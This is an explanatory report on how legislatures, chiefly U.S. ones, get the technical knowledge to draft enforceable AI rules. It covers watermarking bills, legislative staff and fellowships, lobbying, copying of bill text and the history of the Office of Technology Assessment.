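# How legislatures acquire the technical capacity to write enforceable AI rules

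## What makes an AI rule enforceable

Legislatures in many countries are writing binding rules on what companies must test before selling an AI system, what they must tell its users, and what happens if they don't comply. Writing such rules takes technical capacity, which is a legislature's ability to get technical knowledge, judge it, and use it when drafting a rule, delegating the details, or revising the rule later.

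The need for that capacity has grown quickly, most visibly in the United States. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills between the start of 2026 and mid-June, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in Transformer, an online publication on AI policy. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker run by the government-relations firm MultiState, lists fewer than 200 for all of 2023. Totals vary because trackers differ on what counts as an AI bill. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. Most bills fail, and by 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted a total of 109 AI laws, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

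Most of the people voting on these bills have no technical training. In March 2025, 231 of 7,523 state legislators had a background in science, engineering or healthcare, including 22 engineers, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Declining STEM Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (2025). The figure is somewhat too low because its source, the Eagleton Institute of Politics' *Scientists in State Politics* (2023) database, counts scientists and engineers only if they hold a master's or doctoral degree. It would miss a legislator with a bachelor's degree and twenty years of programming experience, for example. But even three times as many would be less than a tenth of state legislators. Congress is similar. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) lists 10 engineers, 2 physicists and 5 software executives among its 541 members, while nearly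 half the senators have practised law.

Legislators' lack of technical expertise is partly by design. Voters in a representative democracy choose people from many walks of life, as Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out in Transformer, and few of those people will be leading experts in any science. Legislatures therefore have to get technical knowledge from people other than their members. Congress had an office for this, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but closed it in 1995.

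### Who makes the rules

The European Union can pass laws that bind all 27 member countries. The European Commission, its executive arm, proposes a law. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, then amend the proposal and must agree on the final text. The EU AI Act became law this way and entered into force in August 2024. In July 2026, Parliament and the Council amended it with Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. The Commission, its AI Office and national authorities share enforcement.

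The U.S. Congress does more of the work on its own bills than legislatures in parliamentary systems, where government civil servants do much of it. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute (Prabhakar, R S et al., *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026), so federal agencies use powers from older laws and the states supply many of the binding rules.

Some state legislatures work nearly full time. In many others, members need a second job to live on and have few staff. The State Innovation Exchange's *The State of State Legislatures* gives early-2020s averages of 1.7 staff per legislator in part-time legislatures and 4.4 across all states, compared with 36.7 per member of Congress. Federal law can override state law, and the White House has put pressure on the states even without a federal statute. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge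 state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome.

### One rule from idea to penalty

Many legislatures have tried to require companies to mark AI output so that people can tell a machine-made picture or recording from a real one. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 bills and laws on such marking, nearly all of them American, with what the technology can do. California's SB 942 (2024), one of the few that passed, illustrates each step from the initial idea to a penalty.

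Bills often start from a vague idea. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that people in Congress come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI". Whoever drafts the bill then needs technical knowledge. The drafters of SB 942 had to know that a mark can be visible or hidden in the file, and that the two fail in different ways. They also had to know how much information a hidden mark can hold, because the law calls for it to carry a list of details, including the date and time of creation. That capacity depends on the medium. Current methods for text typically store only a few bits, less than a computer normally uses for one letter, so requiring the same list in a bill about text would rule out hidden watermarks altogether.

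When a committee takes testimony and amends a draft rule, companies send witnesses who know the technology. A requirement that these witnesses call impossible may be impossible or just expensive, so the committee needs someone working for it who can tell which.

After the governor signs a bill, correcting a mistake in its wording takes another bill. SB 942 requires the hidden mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible.

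Next, a regulator or another body translates the statute into specifics through secondary rules. SB 942 already contains a good deal of detail, including a requirement that the provider's detection tool work through both a web address and a programming interface. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty but leaves more open. It requires marking in a machine-readable format, and a voluntary code and Commission guidelines fill in the rest. The people who write secondary rules probably need more technical knowledge than anyone else in the process.

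The company then has to show evidence, which under SB 942 means the mark itself and the public detection tool. Fábrega and colleagues found that of the fourteen bills that required hidden marks, only SB 942 and one other mentioned detection. Read literally, the other twelve would let a company comply by using a mark that nobody can detect.

An inspector decides from the evidence whether the company met its duty. No method can establish with certainty that AI made a given picture, so an unmarked picture from the internet proves little. The inspector can learn a lot more by making pictures with the company's own system, cropping and compressing them, and running them through the detection tool, but that takes access and some skill.

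An enforceable rule also needs a sanction, which in California is $5,000 for each violation. The drafter has to define a violation with the technology in mind. A service that produces a million unlawful pictures a day would owe $5 billion a day if each picture counted as a violation, but $5,000 if each day did.

Last, the company can go to court. Every bill that made AI providers responsible for marking outputs defined the duty so broadly that literal compliance could be impossible. If a user asks a chatbot for a single vowel, for example, the one-letter answer has no room for a watermark. A judge would probably not read the text that strictly, but neither the company nor the inspector can know in advance where the judge will draw the line.

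### Five tests

A rule can fail at any of these steps. Five tests, used in all the later sections, identify the common failures. A rule that passes all five is an enforceable provision.

1. Scope: can a company tell whether the rule covers it?
2. Duty: can an inspector tell from evidence whether the company met it?
3. Enforcer: does someone have the power, the access and the staff to check?
4. Revision: can the technical detail change without a new statute?
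5. In force: did the rule take effect, and has it survived the courts and repeal?

The marking bills often define their scope badly. Seventeen of the 43 documents covered anything in which AI had played any part. Phone cameras adjust photographs with AI and word processors correct grammar with it, so on a literal reading a holiday snapshot could need a label. Six bills did not define AI. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology firms with an interest in lighter rules, also complains of overly broad definitions in the year's state bills, but academic researchers found much the same problem in an earlier batch.

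A duty defined by a phrase such as "clear and conspicuous" leaves an inspector to guess what counts. Pennsylvania's H 2660 was far more specific, calling for a mark covering 30% of the content at no less than 50% opacity. Anyone could check that in seconds, but the mark would also spoil the picture, so a rule can pass the tests for enforceability and still be a bad idea.

Twenty-two of the 43 documents named no penalty. Twenty-six put the duty on people who use AI tools rather than the companies that make them, so an enforcer has many more parties to watch. A statute can also be deliberately soft. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, for example, the government may request information and publish the names of those who do not comply, but it cannot fine a private company.

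Whether a rule can be revised is harder to judge from its text. Six bills tried to allow for revision by requiring marks as durable as is "technically feasible". This lets the standard change, but nobody decides when it has changed, so a company that complied in spring may be in breach by autumn without notice.

Only seven of the 43 documents became law. Louisiana's legislature passed a marking bill, but the governor vetoed it, citing free-speech concerns and the need for more study. Enacted laws can also be weakened later, as in Colorado, where legislators passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and drastically cut it back in 2026.

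Prabhakar and colleagues score national AI policies on similar criteria, including clarity, enforceability, institutional capacity, measurability and adaptability. They grade only the written policies and note that a high score is not evidence of enforcement. They also grade legal force separately from detail, which is useful because a detailed policy may not be binding. Singapore's frameworks, for example, give companies quite specific practices to follow but are voluntary. The fifth test goes beyond their method because it covers what happened to a rule after enactment.

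### Redrafting "AI systems must be safe"

An invented example shows what a drafter has to know. Suppose a legislature starts with the sentence "AI systems must be safe." Nobody could say whom it binds, what breaches it, who checks or how to update it. The drafter begins by picking a harm, say chatbots that tell people to take too much of a medicine, and then deals with scope:

> A company that offers a chatbot to the public must make it safe if the chatbot answers questions about medicine doses and had more than 100,000 users in this state last year.

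The drafter needs to know that people ask general chatbots medical questions. Nobody sells these chatbots as medical products, so a definition based on marketing would miss most of the problem. Many chatbots are also apps built on another firm's model. The marking bills often left it unclear which of the two firms had to act, and this draft binds the one that offers the chatbot to the public. The drafter also needs to find out whether companies can count users by state when people can use the chatbot without an account.

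"Safe" still has to go. The drafter replaces it with something an inspector can measure:

> Before release, and after every change to the underlying model, the company must ask the chatbot 1,000 questions that the Department of Health selects. The chatbot passes if no more than five answers recommend a dose above the maximum on the medicine's approved label.

This takes some pharmacology, for the label, and some statistics. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a test can put a bound on its error rate but cannot confirm that it never errs. If the law asked 100 questions and allowed no errors, a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to 1% of questions would still pass about 37% of the time (0.99^100). With 1,000 questions and five errors allowed, it would pass about 7% of the time, while a chatbot with an error rate of 0.25% would pass about 96% of the time. The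 longer test separates good products from bad ones far better, even though it allows some errors. The Department also has to keep its questions secret, since a company could otherwise train the chatbot on them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the general point that a checkable rule, such as a required benchmark score, may not fully capture the goal behind it. A chatbot could pass every question on a 1,000-question benchmark and still mislead a frightened parent in a long, confused conversation. Drafters can narrow the gap between rule and goal with more realistic questions, but they cannot close it.

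For the enforcer the draft needs powers and records:

> The company must keep the answers and a working copy of the tested version for two years. The Department may repeat the test at any time and may fine the company up to $5,000 for each day it offers a chatbot that has not passed.

A drafter who did not know how often companies replace their models would leave out the requirement to keep a working copy, and the version in question would no longer exist when the Department came to test it. A company that rents its model from another firm may have no copy to keep, so the law may have to bind the supplier as well. The Department also needs a pharmacist, someone who can run 1,000 questions automatically, and a budget to pay both.

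Revision comes last:

> The Department may by regulation change the number and form of the questions and the permitted number of errors, and must review them every year. It may not permit an error rate above 1%.

The drafter has to guess which parts of the rule will become outdated. The reference to typed questions will, once people show a chatbot a photograph of the pill bottle or ask it to place the order. The 1% ceiling stays in the statute because how much danger to accept is a political choice that elected officials should make. No wording can guarantee that the rule passes the fifth test, because a company could still argue in court that it restricts speech, and the next legislature could repeal it.

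### Detail in the statute or delegation

The last clause of that draft involves the basic choice in this field. A legislature can write the technical detail into the statute, or it can state the duty and delegate the binding specifics to a regulator, an attorney general or, in the EU, the Commission.

Putting the details in the statute has advantages. Companies can read their duties on the day the law passes, elected members have voted on every word, and nobody has to wait for an agency. But the drafters need the technical knowledge when they write the law, and any mistake stays until the legislature fixes it. Colorado's H 1147, which became law, requires people who use AI tools for certain communications to embed the tool's name and the date and time of creation in the file's metadata. Fábrega and colleagues suspect that most of these people do not know how to do this.

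A legislature can delegate the details of a rule to people who have more time and expertise and can change those details faster. Ten of the 43 marking documents directed government agencies to develop standards, and the researchers suggest that a legislature could name the properties it cares about and leave standards bodies to specify them. The EU's marking duty has several layers that differ in legal force. According to *Watermarking* (2026), Article 50 is binding, the code is voluntary, and the guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Article but do not change it. On 8 July 2026 the Commission assessed the code as adequate for meeting the marking duties, so companies can follow it as a recognised way to comply or find another.

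A legislature needs technical knowledge even to delegate well. It has to distinguish technical questions from political ones, or it will hand over choices that belong to it. It has to pick a body that can do the work and estimate what the work will cost. It also has to give instructions that the agency can follow. For example, a watermark that survives more kinds of editing generally degrades the picture or text more. If a legislature orders an agency to secure the most durable watermark possible and doesn't mention quality, no sensible agency can carry out the order as written. When the agency's draft comes back, with comments from every company it would bind, members need to understand enough to notice if the rule has become too weak to be effective.

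Timing is also a problem because a statute can set a date for a duty before anyone has written the details. The EU AI Act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, for much of what makers of high-risk systems must do. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that the Act's operation depends on these standards being completed. In July 2026, Parliament and the Council revised the schedule for several of the high-risk duties.

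## Legislative staff, outside advisers and borrowed bill text

In the United States, legislators rarely write the first drafts of the bills they sponsor, whether those bills specify the technical detail or delegate it. Aides work out what a bill should do, the legislature's lawyers turn that into statutory language, and both use advice and ready-made text from outside. The legislature pays for some of this knowledge, and companies, foundations and campaign groups pay for the rest.

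### The legislature's own people

Personal staff work for one member and follow many subjects. They know what the member wants and which colleagues might support it, but few have technical training. Only 2% of congressional staff hold a PhD, according to the Brennan Center's *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023). Committee staff, whom each party hires separately, can specialise more because they see many bills on the same subject and follow them through hearings and amendments. Congressional committees lost more than 1,000 staff positions over three decades, and the staff of the House science committee shrank by nearly 45% between 1994 and 2016.

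Each chamber of Congress also has an office of legislative counsel, and state legislatures have similar offices. Their lawyers draft for both parties and leave the policy to the sponsor. They are good at catching undefined terms and contradictory sections, but they have no special way of answering technical questions such as whether a watermark can hold a date. When a sponsor needs to define something unfamiliar, a sensible drafter starts with a definition already in law somewhere. A document from the Oregon Legislature collects AI definitions from other states' statutes for this kind of use. Texas and Vermont define "algorithm" in the same words, as a computerised procedure made up of "a set of steps used to accomplish a determined task". That would cover a spreadsheet adding up a column, though whether this matters depends on how the word is used in the rest of the bill.

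Members of Congress can ask the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which Congress funds to serve both parties, for background. Staffers trust CRS and the other support agencies, and the Brennan Center reports that even those with the strongest political views trusted them twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics. But CRS had 609 employees to cover every subject in 2015, over 27% fewer than in 1994, and it no longer lends experts to committees. E. Thomas Coleman, a former congressman, recalled that CRS gave him a good baseline but that he often needed other experts for the rest. In a 2016 survey, 81% of senior congressional staffers called access to nonpartisan expertise very important, but 24% were very satisfied with the access they had.

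Some of Congress's mistakes look like the result of limited technical capacity. In 2009 it passed a law providing $30 billion to digitise medical records, but the law did not address how hospitals would transfer the records to each other. Between 2005 and 2011 it spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of border sensors and cameras that Boeing built but did not test adequately. There was evidence of technical problems by 2007, but Congress seems to have relied on testimony from that year describing the technology as proven. The Brennan Center also cites a 2016 draft bill that would have effectively banned end-to-end encryption, though this is a weaker example because the bill's sponsors may have understood its effects.

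Hearings cost a committee little because witnesses prepare at their own expense, which favors groups with money. The political scientist Kevin Leyden found that the groups most likely to testify are those that can afford their own Washington lobbyists. Each party also picks witnesses to suit its case. When Republicans invited three climate sceptics to a 2017 hearing, the Democratic staff looked for the most outspoken opponent they could find. Members at such a hearing learn that experts disagree, but not how many are on each side. In 2019 the House Natural Resources Committee instead used an online platform to collect comments on an environmental bill, and about half of them went into the final text. Many dealt with technical matters, such as the health risks of chemical exposure, and nobody needed a lobbyist to submit one. Staff still had to read all the comments and decide which were right.

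### Resources and statutory detail

John Huber and Charles Shipan tested whether better-resourced legislatures write more detailed laws in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002). They argue that a legislature that distrusts the executive wants to constrain it with precise instructions, but can do so only if it has the time and knowledge to write them. To measure detail, they counted the words in state laws from the 1990s on managed care in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and they used legislators' pay as their measure of capacity. Laws were longer where legislators were better paid and where the legislature and the governor were in political conflict. They also found that in parliamentary democracies, minority and coalition governments tended to write longer labour laws than single-party majorities.

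Technical capacity allows a legislature to write detailed law, and distrust of the regulator gives it a reason to, so a well-staffed legislature that trusts its regulator may reasonably write a short law. Word counts are also a rough measure. Pennsylvania's marking bill fixed the size and opacity of a label in a single line, while many long bills don't specify who enforces them.

### Fellows on loan

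Outside organisations fill some of the gap by placing and training staff. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship trains mid-career staff who already work in Congress or the administration. The foundation also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

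A placed fellow can give staff technical help while they negotiate the text, which a drafting lawyer or a CRS report can't. Placements usually last only a year or two, though, so fellows tend to leave, and take their knowledge with them, before anyone has to fix the law.

Private money pays for these programmes. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding Horizon's fellows. Transformer reports that critics say such fellowships too often have links to the tech industry. A fellow who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to treat it leniently, and one who has just left an AI company may share its assumptions without noticing.

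Kevin Kosar thinks the fellowships do more good than harm, especially when a fellow with technical skills stays in government, but he also sees them as a sign of weakness. "Why are we leaning on the tech private sector to supply brain power," he asked Transformer, when Congress could hire it directly? Neither Kosar nor the critics point to a clause that a fellow changed for better or worse, so the size of the problem is unknown. Congress can't match AI companies' salaries and stock, but Kosar says it needs only people who know considerably more than the average legislator, not people at the cutting edge.

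### Lobbying as a subsidy

According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, so the amounts spent on AI rules are smaller.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, 2006) offers an explanation for why lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to win people over. In its model, a legislator cares about several issues and has limited staff time to divide among them. Suppose an office has 100 hours a month for AI and housing together, and a lobbyist offers 30 hours of research, drafting and vote-counting on AI. The office can now put all 100 of its own hours into housing and still get 30 hours on AI, or put 130 into AI, but it can't put 130 into housing.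 The member's opinions haven't changed, but AI work now takes less of the office's own time, so the member will probably do more of it, along the lines the lobbyist prefers. Hall and Deardorff compare the help to a matching grant, and others call it an information subsidy.

If they are right, the subsidy should matter most where the office has little time of its own, as in part-time legislatures with fewer than two staff per member. It can also skew what members know without anyone lying. If a chipmaker gives accurate briefings on export rules, members will still know more about the costs of those rules than about their benefits, unless somebody pays for a briefing on the benefits too.

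The model fits less well when companies help with a bill that regulates them. Issue One (2023), a campaign group, describes data privacy lobbyists who routinely supply full bill text and "technical" amendments. When a stronger bill gains momentum, several competing bills suddenly appear and overwhelm the few staff available. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, this is more like a tax than a subsidy because it uses up the opposing side's staff time.

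Virginia legislators got both the first draft of their 2021 privacy law and advice on it from people paid by the tech industry. The law's chief sponsor, Senator Dave Marsden, told The Markup that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the draft (*Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation*, 2022). Marsden and his colleagues relied heavily for "neutral answering of questions" on the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that gets most of its money from the tech industry.

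Gregory Dickinson draws a more radical conclusion in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that legislatures and agencies can't gather the detailed, constantly changing information that rules for new technology require, and that large firms end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. He therefore thinks legislators should mostly leave AI to general law on things like fraud and negligence, which courts apply case by case. The Virginia example supports his point about large firms. But a judge in a negligence case also has to learn how the product works, mainly from experts paid by the two sides, and only after someone has been hurt. And the research on copying suggests that some legislatures are better informed than others.

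### Copying from other states

Borrowing bill text takes the least effort. It can be sensible, since the text has already passed one legislature and companies would rather meet one definition than fifty. But copying also spreads mistakes. Missouri Governor Jay Nixon once vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from a model bill. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together businesses and mostly conservative state legislators, had written the model bill as a template for any state to adopt.

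The Missouri case comes from Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, who set out to learn which legislatures copy most. They collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014, and scored how closely each new law matched the most similar earlier one. Their measure, cosine similarity, treats a text as a list of word counts:

cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

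Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times each bill uses word i. If one bill uses "developer" three times and "deployer" four times, and another uses them four and three times, the score on those two words is 24/25, or 96 on the study's scale of 0 to 100. Word order doesn't affect the score, so two bills could score highly while putting opposite duties on the two parties. The scores are useful for comparing states, but they are not the percentage of a law that somebody copied.

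A state can only copy the text of a policy it adopts, so the researchers first modelled which states adopted each policy and then how much text the adopters borrowed. Legislatures with longer sessions, higher staff spending and higher pay copied less. California's legislature is the most professional on the researchers' main index and New Hampshire's is the least, and the model predicts a borrowing score 20.7 points lower in California. With a different index, the gap is about 14 points.

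Of staff spending, session length and salary, staff spending looks most important. Each extra $100,000 of staff spending per legislator was associated with a score 3.9 points lower after controlling for the other two, neither of which then made a clear difference. However, the data violated one of the model's statistical assumptions. When Jansa and colleagues used a method that doesn't need that assumption, the estimate for staff spending stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. States with large staffs also tend to be large, so other characteristics of large states may explain part of the pattern.

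Alexander Hertel-Fernandez traced ALEC's model bills through the states in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014) and found that legislators with less capacity to develop policy themselves relied on them more, as did conservatives. Kristin Garrett and Joshua Jansa reported on the LSE's US politics blog (2015) that legislators drafting laws on self-defence and on insurance cover for abortion drew more on interest groups' templates than on other states' experience. Interest groups were very active on both subjects, so this finding probably overstates how much legislators rely on templates in general.

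There is less evidence on whether copied laws work worse. Jansa told Route Fifty (*The Problem With Copycat Legislation*, 2022) that copying was associated with about a 12% reduction in success for organ-donor registration policies. States with copied policies still got most of the benefit.

### Text reuse in AI bills

The largest study of AI bills so far, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), found less template copying than this literature might suggest. It compared 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 with three model bills, one each from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, ALEC and, reportedly, Workday, a company that sells hiring software. The researchers split every text into sentences and called a bill highly similar if it closely matched at least ten sentences of a model bill.

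Twelve bills resembled the Lawyers' Committee's model, nine resembled Workday's and four resembled ALEC's, for a total of at most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the sample. That proportion is a little misleading because roughly 30% of the bills concerned task forces and many others dealt with deepfakes or schools. If the 21 bills that resembled the Workday or Lawyers' Committee models are all among the 319 that would regulate AI systems to protect consumers, their share of that group is nearer 7%. Matches to Workday's model fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025, perhaps because reporters and campaigners had drawn attention to it. On the other side of the debate, the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 was the closest copy of any model. It follows the Lawyers' Committee's text almost section by section but omits the part on data security. The American Civil Liberties Union, which produced the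 study with Brown University, had endorsed that bill.

The study looked for three templates, so it can't show how much states took from each other. Eunji Emily Kim, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (2025), measured this in more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Much of the similarity came from legislators reintroducing a bill in their own state in a later session, or filing near-duplicates in the same session. Copying between states was limited. A 2026 conference paper, *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, reports the same result from what looks like the same set of bills, and adds that the text copied between states is mostly definitions.

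Definitions decide whom a law covers, so a faulty one can cause scope problems in every bill that copies it. In *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (2026), Pham and colleagues checked for circular definitions and found a loop of three in the AI Civil Rights Act. Such loops can cause lasting disputes. The Fair Credit Reporting Act's definitions of "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" depend on each other, as the paper points out, and people have argued over what the two terms cover ever since.

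Laws on the most advanced models have since provided a clearer example of shared text. California, New York and Illinois now have laws with the same scope, definitions and core duties, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), and a draft federal bill from June 2026 builds on them. Massachusetts' S. 2630 reproduces California's text, while most of the other states' bills add provisions of their own, according to *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company can then read one definition to learn whether it is covered in several states. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the more demanding state bills failed and that those that became law mirrored existing industry practice.

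### The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group

State legislators have also tried to organise the borrowing themselves. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, brought together more than 60 lawmakers in September 2023, and by October 2024 the group had grown to more than 200 from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* (2024). The idea came from data privacy, where companies had complained about facing different laws in each state. Legislators could agree early on concepts and common definitions, and each state could still adapt the rest.

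The group met every two months, alternating between briefings from outside experts and closed sessions for lawmakers and staff. A bipartisan steering committee set the agenda. In December 2024 about 60 members signed an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, which announced draft model bills for January and invited comments. They noted that a model bill from some members did not commit the others. The sharing had already had an effect, since Maroney's own bill had failed in Connecticut but become the model for Colorado's 2024 act.

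The Future of Privacy Forum, which had answered the Virginians' questions about privacy, convened the meetings and was criticised for it. Free-market groups thought the resulting bills would burden small developers. Consumer groups thought the bills were too weak, because they waived their requirements wherever there was "sufficient human review", and one person approving whatever the software suggests might count. Workday, which is facing a discrimination lawsuit over a hiring tool, endorsed the group's efforts. These objections appear in *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work* (2025), a news extract on the website of the R Street Institute, which is one of the free-market critics. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* raises similar complaints about overbroad exemptions and asks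 for money for enforcement. An opinion piece for Fox News blamed both large tech companies and the Biden administration. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz demanded information about the Forum's federal grants, in a letter on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), which he chairs.

The Forum had called itself a neutral convenor when it announced the group's expansion (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, replied to the critics in February 2025 that lawmakers drove the agenda and that no government grant had paid for the work. He also denied any part in the Texas bill that many of the critics had attacked. The bill's sponsor had worked with a conservative Texas think tank instead. In response to the charge of industry money, Polonetsky said he was proud of the Forum's private-sector funding, which makes up over 90% of its total. The Forum also did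 somewhat more than arrange meetings. Its report on the bills of 2023 and 2024 mentions direct work with policymakers on numerous proposals.

None of this shows that companies wrote the group's text. The news outlet The Record had listed Connecticut's SB 2, Maroney's bill, among those that resembled Workday's model, but the bill had fewer than the ten matching sentences that Pham and colleagues required. However, a lobbyist can get an exemption with one sentence, and that kind of influence is hard to detect by comparing texts. A reader would have to know what "sufficient human review" means in a hiring department to see why the phrase matters.

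The Forum withdrew on the day of Polonetsky's reply. Virginia's governor then vetoed that state's bill, and the sponsor of the Texas bill cut it back drastically. The working group continued. In May 2025 one of its leaders, Senator Katie Fry Hester of Maryland, was asking Republicans who had signed the letter to help oppose a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). That September, Princeton University opened a separate venue, which Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, presents as neutral ground for legislators caught between lobbyists and advocacy groups. Legislators choose its topics and academics advise. It aims to build knowledge rather than promote particular bills, so legislators who learn there what a law should require still have to find someone to draft it.

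## Technology assessment offices, from OTA to its successors

Staff, fellows and model bills mostly help legislators with a bill they already want. From 1974 to 1995, the U.S. Congress also had the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied technologies in depth, often while a committee was still deciding what it wanted. Its technology assessments were structured studies that described for legislators what a technology does, its likely effects and the policy options. Several European parliaments still have such an office. Congress gave part of OTA's work to its auditors, and in 2026 a national commission drafted a bill to create another substitute.

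### How OTA produced a study

Under the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, OTA's job was to give Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technologies. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its governing board. Only the board, OTA's director and committee chairs could request a study (Graves and Schuman, *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, 2020). Other members had to persuade a chair, and OTA still received many more requests than it could take on.

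A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began with informal conversations between its staff and a committee's aides. After a formal request, according to OTA's own description of the process, the staff checked that they had the resources, that they could answer the question usefully, and that interest was broad and bipartisan. The director then took a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead.

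The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) recruited a 20-person advisory panel for *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985). A political scientist chaired it, and the members included a retired IBM employee, the director of Atlanta's public library and the legislative counsel of the American Civil Liberties Union. The project team held a workshop at which FBI and customs officials met defence lawyers and sociologists. It also sent a questionnaire to federal agencies, and 35 of the 142 agency units that answered reported using or planning to use electronic surveillance. Few congressional committees would have had the time to collect this information themselves. Justice Department officials, AT&T and several trade associations commented on the draft. The panel members did not have to agree with each other, and OTA took sole responsibility for the text. The expert committees of the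 National Academies, by contrast, usually seek consensus.

OTA's reports ended with options instead of recommendations. The surveillance study gave Congress four: do nothing and leave the matter to judges and agencies, extend the existing wiretap law to new technologies, set up new controls on government databases, or amend the law on computer crime. OTA discouraged the first by warning that it would prolong uncertainty and ignore judges who had asked Congress for guidance, but it left members to choose among the others and decide how strict to make each one.

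A full OTA assessment took 18 months on average and could run to hundreds of pages. OTA produced some 750 reports in all, and when Congress closed it, it had around 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. At that final budget, a report cost very roughly $600,000 on average, although the total includes short papers as well as large studies. The money also paid for expertise that committees could consult directly. Someone who had spent 18 months on a subject could answer a committee's question about it by telephone, and Graves and Schuman think this shared expertise was at least as important as the reports.

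### The surveillance study and the 1986 privacy act

Congress's main wiretap law, passed in 1968, protected only communications that a person could overhear, and only on public telephone networks. It didn't cover e-mail or data passing between computers. In 1983 Robert Kastenmeier, who chaired a House Judiciary subcommittee, asked OTA to study the problem. He released the results on 24 October 1985 at a hearing on his bill and said they gave Congress "the intellectual groundwork for legislative solutions" (House Judiciary Committee hearing record, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act*, 1986). Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act a year later.

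Work on the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 began before the release of the OTA study that appears to have led to it. Kastenmeier introduced his bill five weeks before he released the study, and the Department of Justice's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (P.L. 99-508)* page lists an earlier House bill from October 1984. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the Senate bill, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), traces the legislation to a 1984 letter in which Senator Patrick Leahy asked the Attorney General whether the wiretap law covered e-mail. The report gives OTA's study one paragraph. Kastenmeier himself called the bill largely a response to the concerns of the communications industry.

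Most of the changes the Senate committee explains also came from elsewhere. The Federal Communications Commission wanted a clause on satellite interference after a man in Florida disrupted an HBO broadcast. Radio hobbyists worried they might commit a crime by tuning past somebody's phone call, so the senators changed the required state of mind from "willful" to "intentional". The rules on stored messages followed an existing law on bank records.

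OTA probably did help with the basic approach. Its witness, Fred Weingarten, told Kastenmeier's subcommittee that the network was changing too fast for a law to define particular paths through it, calling one a phone call and another electronic mail. He compared the attempt to writing "with ink on flowing water" and thought a comprehensive approach like the bill's might be the only technically feasible one. The final Act defined "electronic communication" very broadly. Weingarten's staff had also worked on the subject during the two years the subcommittee spent developing its bill, and may have influenced the text before they published anything. The printed hearings and reports don't show whether they did.

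A comparison of OTA's options with the Act gives a mixed picture:

| Option in OTA's 1985 study | What Congress did in 1986 |
|---|---|
| Protect all telephone calls alike, including cellular and cordless | Protected cellular calls but left out the radio part of cordless calls |
| Protect data sent between computers | Did so |
| Give e-mail the protection of first-class mail at every stage | Gave less protection to messages stored for more than 180 days |
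| Regulate video surveillance as strictly as wiretaps, or more so | Left it out |
| Create a data protection board | Left it out |

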